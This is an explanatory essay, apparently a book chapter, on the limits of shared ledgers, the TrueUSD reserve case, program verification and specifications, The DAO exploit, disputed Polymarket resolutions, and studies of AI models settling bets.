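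According to the complaint, some of the money was in a speculative offshore commodity fund that aimed to repay investors only once a quarter. The reports did not disclose this and valued the investment at cost. A Dubai judge's reasons in a related case, Black (2025), record an allegation that $97 million of the reserves went into a Cayman commodity fund between July and December 2020. If this was the same fund and it had received all the money by the date of the report, only about $235 million would have remained outside it, about $67 million less than the tokens required.

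In March 2021 TrustToken wrote that applications could "automatically verify on-chain" that every TrueUSD token had a dollar behind it. At most, an application could have read a figure that somebody had reported to the blockchain. A year later, $565 million of the reserves was in an investment fund, equal to 37% of the face value of all the tokens. In August 2022 TrueUSD's new owner asked the fund to return as much as possible, and by October the fund had failed to pay on time. A report from March 2023 still described such investments as highly liquid.

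By September 2024 the fund made up more than 99% of the remaining reserve. Large redemptions could cause this without any new investment in the fund. For example, if $500 million of a $2 billion reserve is stuck in a fund, the fund is 25% of the reserve. After holders redeem $1.495 billion from the rest, it is 99%.

According to the SEC, TrueCoin and TrustToken settled without admitting or denying its charges, so the charges were never tested at trial. Techteryx, TrueUSD's current owner, alleges that it was the victim of a fraud that sent $456 million of the reserves to a commodity trader in the United Arab Emirates. A Dubai court froze the trader's assets up to that amount in February 2025. *Order with Reasons of H.E. Justice Michael Black* (Black, 2026) scheduled a hearing for late October 2026 on whether the trader and its director were in contempt of court.

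Anyone can follow TrueUSD tokens between accounts, but the token's owner, Techteryx, has gone to court in Hong Kong, Dubai and Australia over the dollars meant to back them. In October 2026 an Australian court ordered a related company to hand over documents. Australasian Lawyer's *WA Supreme Court grants TrueUSD owner pre-action discovery against Aria company* (2026) reports that Techteryx had three pages of that company's bank records, which did not show where its money had come from. The court made no finding on liability.

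### When a permanent record is worth having

Defenders of blockchain records can accept this and still argue that a permanent, shared record makes lying riskier. Suppose the winery signs for 600 bottles leaving its cellar, and the warehouse signs for 588 arriving. If each kept its own books, either could later change its number. On a shared ledger both numbers remain, so everyone can see that twelve bottles are unaccounted for. If the warehouse manager had stolen the twelve bottles and signed for 600, the next honest count would reveal the shortage, and the manager would have to explain the signature.

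Hope and Ludlow give an example from Mexico, where until a few years ago a single notary's office kept the record of who owned a property. People bribed or threatened notaries to change the record. If many computers had held copies, the owner could have shown that somebody had changed it. A corrupt notary could still have added a forged sale as a new entry, but it would have carried the notary's signature, and the owner's earlier entry would have survived as evidence.

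Open records also helped outsiders in two of the cases above. A website that tracks RealT's tokens showed when the company had sold the last of them for the 39 houses, and reporters compared those dates with the deeds. Badgley and Cullenward worked from Verra's ordinary database, but they credit blockchains with showing later trades, which conventional registries usually don't do. In the TrueUSD case, the regulator could identify who had signed the misleading reports without a blockchain, because the companies had published the reports and copies survived.

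A shared ledger is therefore most useful when several parties see different parts of the same events and none of them would trust another to keep the records. The signatures must also be traceable to people who can be held responsible, since proof that an anonymous account made a false entry doesn't identify anyone to sue. Someone still has to count the bottles or visit the houses, because without those checks the ledger only preserves false entries for longer.

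University degrees need less checking of this kind. Caldarelli describes academic records that MIT signs and puts on Bitcoin's blockchain. Anyone can post a fake MIT certificate there, but only MIT can sign one with its key. Employers who trust MIT can rely on the signature, because the university itself awards the degree.

The shipping company Maersk abandoned TradeLens, its blockchain project for cargo records. Caldarelli, an outside academic, explains the decision by saying that a blockchain whose users still depend on third parties becomes a slow and expensive version of an ordinary system. Maersk may have had other reasons. But if shippers and ports already trust one company to run a database, that company could publish a hash of its records every day, much as the US government published a hash of its GDP report. Shippers and ports could then detect later changes without running a blockchain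 of their own.

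## Correct relative to what: programs, specifications and purposes

A program can fail its users even when every report it receives is true. Suppose the gauge at the bridge is accurate and the reporters are honest, but the programmer who wrote the flood policy typed 40 metres instead of 4. The river never rises that high, so the contract never pays, and every node that reruns the code gets the same result. This check doesn't reveal the mistake, because the nodes only test whether their results match. To find it, somebody has to compare the code with a statement of what the policy should do.

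Computer scientists call such a statement a specification. They usually divide it into a precondition, which describes the inputs that the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs for each of them. A program p is correct relative to a precondition P and a postcondition Q if the following holds for every input x:

If P(x) is true, then p finishes and Q(x, p(x)) is true.

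For the flood policy, x could be a list of the hourly water levels in March. P(x) is true if no hour is missing. Q(x, y) is true if the payout y is $10,000 when at least one level is above 4 metres, and $0 when none is. The program with the typing error is incorrect relative to this specification, because it pays nothing when the river reaches 4.3 metres. It is correct relative to a specification that has 40 metres in place of 4.

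A test shows that a program gives an acceptable output for one input, whereas a proof covers every input that meets the precondition, including those nobody thought to test. For example, to prove that a program finds the highest level in a list, one shows that after each step it has stored the highest level so far. This is true after the first level, and every further step keeps it true, so it is true at the end of a list of any length. McCarthy (1989) writes in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct by this method, Turing as early as 1948. Today, software called a verifier checks the steps of such proofs.

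### Five attempts to specify sorting

Specifications are easy to get wrong, even for a task that everyone understands. Suppose a program has to sort whole numbers, so that 3, 1, 3, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3, 3. The obvious postcondition is that the output is in order, meaning that no number is smaller than the one before it. An empty list satisfies this because it has no numbers to be out of order. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list can therefore easily be proved correct relative to this specification.

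One can repair the specification by adding requirements:

| Requirement on the output | An output for 3, 1, 3, 2 that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| It is in order | An empty list |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only values from the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| It also contains every value from the input | 1, 2, 2, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each value exactly as often as the input does | 1, 2, 3, 3 |

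The output 1, 2, 2, 3 has the right length and the right values, but a 2 has replaced one of the 3s. Counting how often each value occurs rules this out. For any list of numbers, only one output satisfies the requirement in the last row.

A program can satisfy the specification for sorting a list and still be useless, because the definition of correctness requires the program to finish but doesn't limit how long it takes. For example, a program could try every possible ordering of the list until it found one that was in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years.

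The requirement is also incomplete for lists of anything more complicated than numbers. Suppose a bank sorts payments by date, and on 3 March a customer with an empty account deposited $100 and then withdrew $80. The list is in order whichever payment comes first, but if the withdrawal comes first, the account appears overdrawn. The bank needs to add a requirement that payments with the same date keep their original order.

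A specification can also be too strict. If every number in the output had to be larger than the one before it, no program could sort 3, 1, 3, 2 without losing a 3. A precondition that excluded lists with repeated values would solve this problem, but then the program could return anything for 3, 1, 3, 2 and still be correct.

### Program, specification and purpose

Someone who calls a program right may mean that it meets its specification, that the specification fits its purpose, or that the purpose is a good one. A hospital that wants to treat the longest-waiting patients first might use a program that sorts its waiting list by referral date. A proof can show that the program sorts the dates correctly. But if a doctor again refers a patient who has waited a year, and the new date replaces the old one, that patient goes to the back of the list. The program still meets its specification, but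 the specification does not fit the hospital's purpose. Whether the hospital should treat the longest-waiting patients first, rather than the sickest, is a question about medicine and fairness.

A proof can show only whether a program meets its specification, because it relates one formal text to another. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) likewise points out that users who describe a program in ordinary language cannot get a formal guarantee while their intent exists only in their minds. The hospital could write its purpose as a formula and prove that the sorting specification satisfies it, but the formula would be another specification, and somebody would have to judge whether it fitted the purpose.

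It may also be unclear whose purpose counts. In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith (1985) describes a chain of instructions. The people want peace, and the president takes this to mean a strong defence. The defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, whose designers order a system to monitor radar. At the end of the chain, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal on a wire. A proof that the technician's program is correct does not show whether any of the earlier steps made sense.

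### The dispute over proofs of programs

Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much such proofs are worth. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, restated it and used it in their own work. Even then, errors can last. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that proofs about programs are long and shallow, so nobody would want to read them and no community would correct them. They expected that a verifier would never accept a real system.

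That prediction was wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) notes that programmers have since verified the core of an operating system, seL4, and a compiler, CompCert. Software checks the proofs, so it does not matter if people find them too dull to read. The verifier may have faults, but many projects use the same one, so its users have many chances to find them.

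Two shorter arguments in the 1979 paper have held up better. The first is that people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step. The second is that a proof is worth something only if the program and the specification have independent origins. If a programmer changes the specification whenever the proof fails, both can end up with the same mistake. *Letter to the Editor*, a note on one of the replies to the paper, praises some of the paper's observations but objects that it offered a choice only between sensible engineering without proofs and an unrealistic faith in proofs. According to the note, only the most naive supporters of verification held that faith, although there were quite a few of them.

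Smith accepted the proofs but not the word "correctness". He proposed "relative consistency", since a proof shows only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. Both rest on the same simplified model of the world, so neither can reveal what the model leaves out. On 5 October 1960, the radar at an American early-warning station in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the station reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the report doubted it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. The radar's designers had not thought of the moon, so they would have left it out of a specification, and the program could still have been proved consistent with it. Smith still thought that attempting proofs was useful, because it forces programmers to state their model and often exposes errors.

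The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee how a program will perform on a computer, because a running program is a physical process and a chip may fail. Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues called this a straw man in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), saying that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that two of the field's founders, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, had done so in print. Both sides accepted that a proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about that machine, so they disagreed mostly about what the field had promised.

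In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) gives a short refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. If the specification is a statement that is always true, a one-step proof shows that any program satisfies it, even one running on real hardware. The refutation succeeds, but a program verified this way could do anything.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

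By 2017 researchers could check these arguments against working software. Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, a task in which programmers often make mistakes. In more than eight months of reading and testing, the team found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
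|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had saved the new one, so a crash in between lost the data |
| Tools used for verification | 3 | After the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail |
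| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The bottom row is encouraging for verification. Such protocols are hard to write, and the team found many protocol bugs in the records of mature systems without proofs. The proofs had evidently worked where they applied. Most of the bugs in the verified systems arose where the code relied on an assumption about its surroundings. For example, one server assumed that a single network read would always return a whole request, and it crashed when only part of one had arrived. This is the moonrise problem on a small scale. More testing of the connecting code would have helped, and the team's tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

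The other specification bug concerned messages that a network sometimes delivers twice. A counter that receives "add 1" twice from one request should go up by only one. IronFleet's code handled such duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood it, the property they had set out to prove did not cover duplicates. They added a comment to the code saying so. The two teams agreed on what the proof established but not on what users of such a system would expect.

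*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a similar problem in a larger project, in which AI agents wrote and verified security software under human supervision. The verifier confirmed 49,280 conditions. But when the agents' version of SSH, a standard for secure connections, exchanged its first encrypted message with an existing program, the message came out as nonsense. The agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of the secret key. No condition covered the order of the fields, because the proofs for this module showed only that it would not crash or read the wrong memory. Two computers running the faulty version would have calculated the same wrong key and could still have communicated with each other.

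### When AI writes the specification

If AI can write both the program and the proof, people have to supply only the specification, and many researchers now want AI to write that too. If it does, a verifier's approval means very little on its own. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used another team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 solutions to simple programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no postcondition, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. The example in the model's instructions had no postcondition either, so the omission did not violate them. The mistake was to treat the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

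Vempaty and colleagues also ran their own stricter system, which required every program to have a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. In the paper's example of how this can happen, a specification for finding the largest number in a list accepts any answer of zero or more. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

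Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured such failures directly in *Verus-SpecGym* by running the specifications. They asked AI models to write only the preconditions and postconditions for 581 problems from a programming contest, then checked whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected the rest. Contestants had designed some of the test cases to break one another's programs. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A postcondition that requires only that the position contain a 20 also accepts the position of the last 20.

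The best model wrote a faithful specification for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. These models were from spring 2026, and later ones will probably do better. A simpler check, in which a language model was asked whether a specification looked right, missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

People make the same mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit 161 problems with specifications written by people, which other researchers had been using as the right answers. The agents found arguable errors in 80 of them, and the set's creators accepted every finding. The agents' own specifications were valid for up to 98.8% of the problems, but this figure is not comparable with the 77.8%, because the problems were easier and the agents mostly judged their own work. For another 13 problems, the English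 description allowed more than one reasonable reading. Better models cannot resolve this ambiguity, because only the person who wants the program can say which reading they meant.

AI also makes it easier to lose the independence that De Millo and colleagues wanted. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that a model shown a faulty program along with the requirement may write a specification that fits the fault. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found that one model produced 91 programs that passed verification when it wrote its own specifications, and the same number when it received reference ones. But its own specifications left out many requirements. Counting only programs that passed and also covered the requirements, its success rate was 34 percentage points lower with its own specifications.

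An incomplete specification can still catch bugs. For example, the postcondition "the output is as long as the input" would have caught the sorting program that returned an empty list. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes tests on large Java projects in which postconditions written by AI caught one in eight real bugs, including some that an established tool had missed.

### The DAO

A 2016 dispute over the standard for judging a program involved about $60 million. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and its token holders voted on what to fund. Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws* reports that the fund sold about 1.15 billion tokens for 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. On 17 June, before the fund had invested in anything, someone began to drain it.

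The attacker used a function called splitDAO, which let a holder leave the fund and take their share of the ether into a new one. In simplified form, it worked like this:

1. Look up the holder's balance and work out their share.
2. Move that share to the new fund.
3. Make a payment to the holder's account.
4. Set the holder's balance to zero.

On Ethereum, an account can be a smart contract, and a payment to it can run its code. The attacker's code responded to the payment by calling splitDAO again. The function had not yet reached the last step, so it found the old balance and moved the same share a second time. If the share was 100 ether and the code called the function 30 times, 3,000 ether would leave the fund before the balance became zero. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares this to a cash machine that pays out before it deducts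 the money from the account. The attacker moved 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund. Setting the balance to zero before making any payment would have prevented the attack.

Some supporters of smart contracts hold that the code is the contract, meaning that users agree to whatever the program does and to nothing else. Nobody then needs a judge to interpret the agreement, but the program becomes its own specification. The postcondition is "the output is whatever this program returns", which every program satisfies, so no program can be incorrect. On this view, nothing went wrong when the attacker called a function that the contract offered to every holder and received what the code provided. The flood policy with 40 metres in it would also be correct.

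The people who built and used The DAO did not judge it that way. In *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, Daian (2016) points out that the fund's creators already knew the dangerous pattern and had fixed it in a planned update to the code, so they regarded it as a fault before anyone had lost money to it. On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016) called it a vulnerability in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* and explained that the attacker could not take the ether out of the new fund immediately. This gave people time to decide what to do.

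An update to Ethereum's rules on 20 July moved the diverted ether to a recovery address, and holders who accepted the change could exchange their tokens for the ether they had put in, according to LexBlog. The attacker's transactions had passed every check, and no node had made an error. A node whose owner rejected the update would have continued to treat those transactions as final. The withdrawals were wrong only according to what people had understood the fund to be for, which was not part of the ledger. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* says the episode helped to establish what Buterin calls Ethereum's "social layer", the people who decide the network's priorities.

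One could object that the majority was protecting its money rather than applying a standard, and self-interest does explain why people acted in this case. The stolen ether was about 4% of all ether at the time, and Fortune notes that the attacker could have used it to destabilise the whole system. Users robbed through the same fault in a small contract could hardly have expected the whole network to change its rules for them. But self-interest does not explain why almost anyone who hears about the cash machine calls it broken, including people with no money in it. Nor does the reversal show that a majority always judges such cases well, since it could use the same power to take back an honest payment.

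### Who checks the specification?

A program is correct only relative to a specification, but the specification seems to need something to be correct relative to as well, and so on without end. In practice, the chain ends when somebody reads a statement and judges that it describes what they wanted. That judgement can be mistaken, so verification helps only if the specification is easier to judge than the program.

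In mathematics, a theorem's statement is usually simpler than its proof. De Millo and colleagues observe that one can state the four-colour theorem precisely to a child, although mathematicians failed for generations to prove it. If a verifier has accepted a million-line proof, a reader who trusts the verifier needs to check only the statement and the definitions it uses. A careless definition of "map" could make the theorem trivial, but the definitions are short and anyone can read them. Similarly, the specification for sorting numbers fits in a sentence, while fast sorting programs can be intricate.

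Ordinary software is harder to specify. De Millo and colleagues mention that the French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 rates of pay, and that specifications of large systems are often about as long as the systems themselves and may change every day. A reader of such a specification is no better off than a reader of the code. One can still prove that a long program meets a short requirement, for example that no holder of a fund can ever withdraw more than their share. Anyone could have understood that requirement, and an attempt to prove that The DAO's code met it would have failed. But the requirement would not have covered the rest of what the fund was supposed to do.

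People can also judge a specification by its consequences. Few readers would notice at a glance that "the output is in order" is too weak a specification for sorting, but it accepts an empty list as the answer for 3, 1, 3, 2, which is plainly wrong. The tests by Agarwal and colleagues work this way. Fonseca and colleagues suggest damaging a verified program on purpose to see whether it still passes, as IronFleet's did. If it does, the specification probably lacks a requirement. Both methods find only the gaps that somebody's examples reach, and the cases that cause trouble later are often ones nobody imagined.

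A finished original can sometimes serve as the specification, so nobody has to write one. *AfterVibe* (2026) recovers written specifications from people's conversations with AI programmers, and counts a specification as correct if AI can use it to produce code that behaves like the existing program. Similarly, a museum might have a working copy of an old computer game but not its source code. If programmers write new source code that compiles to exactly the same file, the copy is right in every detail, and nobody has had to describe the game. Unlike The DAO's code under the slogan, the rebuilt program can be checked against something other than itself. But it will also reproduce the original's mistakes, such as a crash on level 40, and the museum will have to decide whether it wants visitors to see them.

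## When a written rule meets a case nobody foresaw

Bets and insurance policies need specifications too. A contract's resolution rule defines the event that triggers payment, and people usually write it in ordinary language. The flood policy, for example, pays if the water at the bridge rises above 4 metres in March. Suppose an ice jam pushes slush up to the 4.3-metre mark while the water underneath stands at 3.6 metres. The homeowner and the insurer agree on both numbers but disagree about whether slush counts as water.

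Whoever wrote "water" was not careless, because a word can be clear in every case people have met so far and still leave open whether it applies to a new one. Philosophers call this open texture. Unlike an ordinary vague phrase such as "near the bridge," which is unclear from the day it is written, "water" caused no trouble until the ice came. The insurer can add a clause about slush next year, but the wording of that clause may also leave a later case open, such as a river carrying mud.

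Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not state what should happen in every situation. Sometimes nobody thought of the missing situation, but often covering it wasn't worth the trouble. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 for a clause about ice, ice jams affect one policy in 1,000, and each resulting dispute costs $5,000 to settle. The clause saves $5 per policy on average, so it is worth including for an insurer that sells a thousand policies but not for one that sells ten. Some gaps will always remain, so it matters a lot who has the right to fill them. With an ordinary contract, the parties can renegotiate or go to court.

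A smart contract's code gives a result for every input, but somebody still has to choose the input. The flood contract only compares a number with 4, so a person has to decide whether slush counts as water, and therefore whether to send 4.3 or 3.6. The code's effect also depends on which rules the nodes follow. Ethereum, for example, changed its rules to return ether to The DAO's investors.

### What a perfect recording would settle

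In the Paris weather bets, people suspected that a reading was false. That is a dispute about facts rather than meaning, because it would end if everyone had a complete and accurate recording of the event.

In March 2026, Polymarket held back payouts on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei was "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February. Users had bet more than $115 million and were arguing about the timeline of an attack, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). A timestamped recording would have settled most of that argument, but it would not have helped in the dispute over the slush, where both sides already knew everything a recording could show.

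The usual protections against false reports don't help much when people dispute what a term means. A signature can prove that a photograph is genuine, and a hundred witnesses can confirm what it shows, but people may still disagree about what to call it.

### A jacket at a NATO summit

In 2025 Polymarket offered a bet titled "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", which covered 22 May to 30 June. In that period the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that some bettors called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or that the pieces did not match. People proposed and disputed both answers, and the question went to the holders of UMA's token, who chose "no".

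The bet had drawn more than $200 million in trades. Bettors who lost complained that a few people controlled the vote and that the voters had imposed a subjective reading. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the result.

Everyone could see the photographs, so the voters had no information that the bettors lacked. They chose a definition of "suit" after people had already bet. Some definitions were still better than others, since nobody would have accepted pyjamas as a suit. But the better reading depends partly on why people cared about the question. Someone betting on whether the president would give up military-style clothes had good reason to count the jacket, while someone betting on formal tailoring did not. The word "suit" had served both purposes until the summit, when the president wore a jacket that fit only one of them.

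UMA rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, which works best when the true answer is the obvious choice. When the facts don't settle the answer, voters have to look for another cue about how the others will vote, and in the next large dispute Polymarket gave them one.

### Thirty-two bitcoins

Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, is a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin. On 1 June 2026 it announced in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May at an average price of $77,135, or about $2.5 million in total. It was the company's first sale since 2022. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that Polymarket's customers had traded more than $60 million on a contract titled "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?". The contract's cut-off was 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 31 May.

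Even a bet about bitcoin needed a report from outside the ledger, because Bitcoin's nodes can confirm that coins moved from one address to another, but not that somebody sold them. Once the filing appeared, the only dispute was whether a sale in May counted if nobody outside the company could confirm it until June.

Twice, somebody proposed "no" and somebody else disputed it. Polymarket told voters in a bulletin that nothing had confirmed a sale within the contract's timeframe, adding, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." A voter who expected others to follow the bulletin had a financial reason to follow it too. The result was "no", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026).

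The losers argued that the question was about when Strategy sold, not when it filed. One of them had bet $19,610 and would have received about $200,000. Their reading fits the title better, and people date most events by when they happen. A football match that ends at 11:55 p.m. is dated to that day, even if the newspapers print the score the next morning.

The other side is right that a contract has to close at some point, because otherwise a filing two years later could reverse a payout. That justifies limiting how long people wait for evidence, but this evidence arrived the next day, before the contract had settled. Polymarket's contracts on a sale by 30 June and by 31 December both settled as "yes" without a dispute, but they don't support either side, because the sale and the filing both came before those dates.

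While the vote was pending, a "yes" contract cost about 12 cents. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, points out that people can keep trading during a dispute and so bet on how the voters will rule. Someone who knew from the filing that Strategy had sold bitcoin in May could therefore buy "yes" and lose all the money they paid for it.

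In July two investors sued Polymarket over the ruling, according to *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (Haberler, 2026). *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes what is probably the same lawsuit, which alleges that Polymarket's method of deciding what is true can be manipulated.

### A permanent peace with 60 days to negotiate

On Sunday 14 June 2026, the United States and Iran reached an agreement to end their war. Polymarket had contracts on whether the two countries would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates, including the next day. To qualify, an agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. Temporary agreements did not count.

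Somebody proposed "yes" that Sunday night, and other users soon disputed it. At that point nobody outside the two governments could read the agreement. According to 杨, in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, supporters of "yes" cited Pakistan's prime minister, who had described the agreement as an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Opponents pointed out that nobody had formally signed anything and that Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days.

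An American official released the text on 17 June. Sim (2026), in *The US and Iran publish their official agreement. Here’s what’s in it*, prints the parts that matter most for the bet:

- In point 1, the two countries and their allies, "by signing this MOU" (memorandum of understanding), declare the "immediate and permanent termination" of military operations. A final deal will confirm this.
- In point 3, they undertake to reach that final deal within 60 days, or longer if both agree.
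- In point 5, Iran undertakes to arrange free and safe passage for commercial ships for 60 days.

On the same day, President Trump called the agreement a memorandum of understanding and said that if he didn't like it, "we'll go back to shooting at them". The Block reported that morning that more than 99% of the voting power had so far backed "yes". "Yes" won, and Struct (2026), a site that lists Polymarket's contracts, shows both the 15 June and 30 June contracts at "Yes 100%".

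Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports $479 million in trading across all the dates, including $177 million on 15 June. One losing bettor, who had staked 100,000 shekels, said Polymarket had ignored repeated appeals, and a group of losing bettors threatened to sue.

Their argument that the peace was only temporary is fairly weak. The 60-day limit in points 3 and 5 applies to the negotiations and the free passage, and point 1 sets no date when fighting may resume. If the final deal is to "confirm" a permanent end to the war, the memorandum presumably already declares one. Trump's remark shows that he might break the agreement, but the rule was about what the agreement stated.

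For the same reason, later events did not show that the voters were wrong. *What has happened between US and Iran since MOU signing?* (Mandt, 2026) reports that by 8 July Trump had called the ceasefire "over" and resumed bombing, but two countries can sign a permanent peace and break it within a month. Many people would still find it absurd that a bet on permanent peace paid out on this agreement, because they wanted to know whether the war was over and the rule depended on the wording of a document.

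The losers had a better argument about the date. Ynetnews describes the 15 June contract as requiring an official signature or public confirmation from both governments that they had signed, and reports that the official signing took place on 17 June. In point 1 the countries declare the end of the war by signing, so they had perhaps not yet declared it on 15 June. Supporters of "yes" could answer that Trump had already announced a completed deal and Iran's Supreme National Security Council had confirmed the memorandum. The answer again depends on wording, here on whether two announcements of a finished deal count as confirmation of a signature. This argument does not affect the 30 June contract, because the signing came well before that date.

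Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, analysed the votes and found that seven wallets held 50.3% of the voting power and all chose "yes". Aganihu also linked at least three wallets that voted "yes" to bets on "yes". These findings are good reasons to distrust the procedure, but they do not explain this result. If 99% of the voting power backed "yes", then so did about 98% of the voting power outside those seven wallets. The other voters may have followed the large holders because voting against them was risky, or they may have read the rule the same way.

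The two rulings of June 2026 are hard to reconcile. In the Strategy dispute, a sale completed before the deadline did not count because the confirmation came a day late, while in the Iran dispute, an agreement counted even though the text and the official signing came two days late. The contracts had different rules, so the rulings do not strictly contradict each other, but the first would have done little to help a bettor predict the second.

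### AI models as judges

An AI model has no bet on the outcome unless somebody gives it one, and it can read a rule in seconds. UMA already has a bot, OOTruthBot, which according to Kota is right about 90% of the time and costs roughly half a cent per question. Several researchers have therefore asked whether models could settle disputed bets.

Wen and colleagues collected Polymarket's records of 140,582 bets up to 27 October 2025. Users had disputed 558 of them, and 259 of those had a final result. For each of the 259, the researchers told five AI models to settle the bet according to Polymarket's rules, searching only for information available before the ruling. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

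In a separate test, four of the models received the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed bets, along with the dates, and had to predict which bets users would dispute. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Agreed with the final result | Gave the same answer all three times | Predicted disputes correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% | 54.1% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% | 47.3% |
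| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% | not tested |

The 89.6% measures agreement with Polymarket's results, not with the truth. A model that correctly rejected "yes" in the minerals bet would be marked wrong. If a model agrees with the voters 90% of the time and the voters are right 95% of the time, its accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if it repeats all their mistakes, to 95%, if it avoids them all. For a bet like the one on the suit, where the dispute is about the definition, it is unclear what accuracy would mean.

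Other features of the test probably make the models look better than they are. The models could search the web, and only an instruction stopped them from reading news of the ruling. The 259 bets probably include some that never reached a vote, because a bet needed only one dispute to enter the sample but two to reach a vote. If a careless first proposal drew a dispute and everybody accepted the next one, the question was presumably easy. Wen and colleagues also do not report how a program that always answered "no" would have scored.

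Kota's three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, did worse after debating than when they voted separately. Kota controlled the evidence more tightly, using a filter that removed any article published more than a day after the bet's resolution date. Always answering "no" would have been right on 59% of the questions. Weighting each model's vote by its confidence was right 83.4% of the time, only half a percentage point more than a simple majority vote.

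The models were right more than 92% of the time on sports and financial questions, but less than 67% of the time on questions about cryptocurrencies and companies. Kota reports a similar pattern in a test by Chainlink, whose single-model oracle scored 99.7% on sports and 84 to 85% on politics and cryptocurrencies. Sports have official results and long-established rules about what counts as a win. Missing evidence may also explain part of the difference, as in the question about Glen Powell.

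Kota proposes letting AI settle only the easy cases. When all three models gave the same answer with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. These cases made up 47% of the questions, or about 560, of which the models got about 12 wrong. People would settle the rest, where the weighted vote would have been right only about 70% of the time. This is a sensible way to save labour, and newer models could probably take on a larger share. But the right answers in this study are the rulings of Kalshi's staff, so it too measures how well AI can imitate the people who now decide.

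Caldarelli argues that AI cannot solve the oracle problem however good it becomes, because the problem is about knowledge as well as technology. AI can help choose sources and detect odd readings, but it still relies on outside reports that somebody has to trust.

The argument is sound for the river, but it does not apply directly to the bet on the suit, where the inputs were accurate. An AI judge would help there only if people agreed beforehand to accept its reading. A contract could, for example, pay out if a named model, given a fixed prompt and photographs from three news agencies, answers that the president wore a suit. Bettors would then know exactly how the bet would be decided, and no large token holder could swing the result. But they would be betting on what the model would answer, just as a flood policy tied to official warnings pays when a warning is issued, whether or not the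 river floods.

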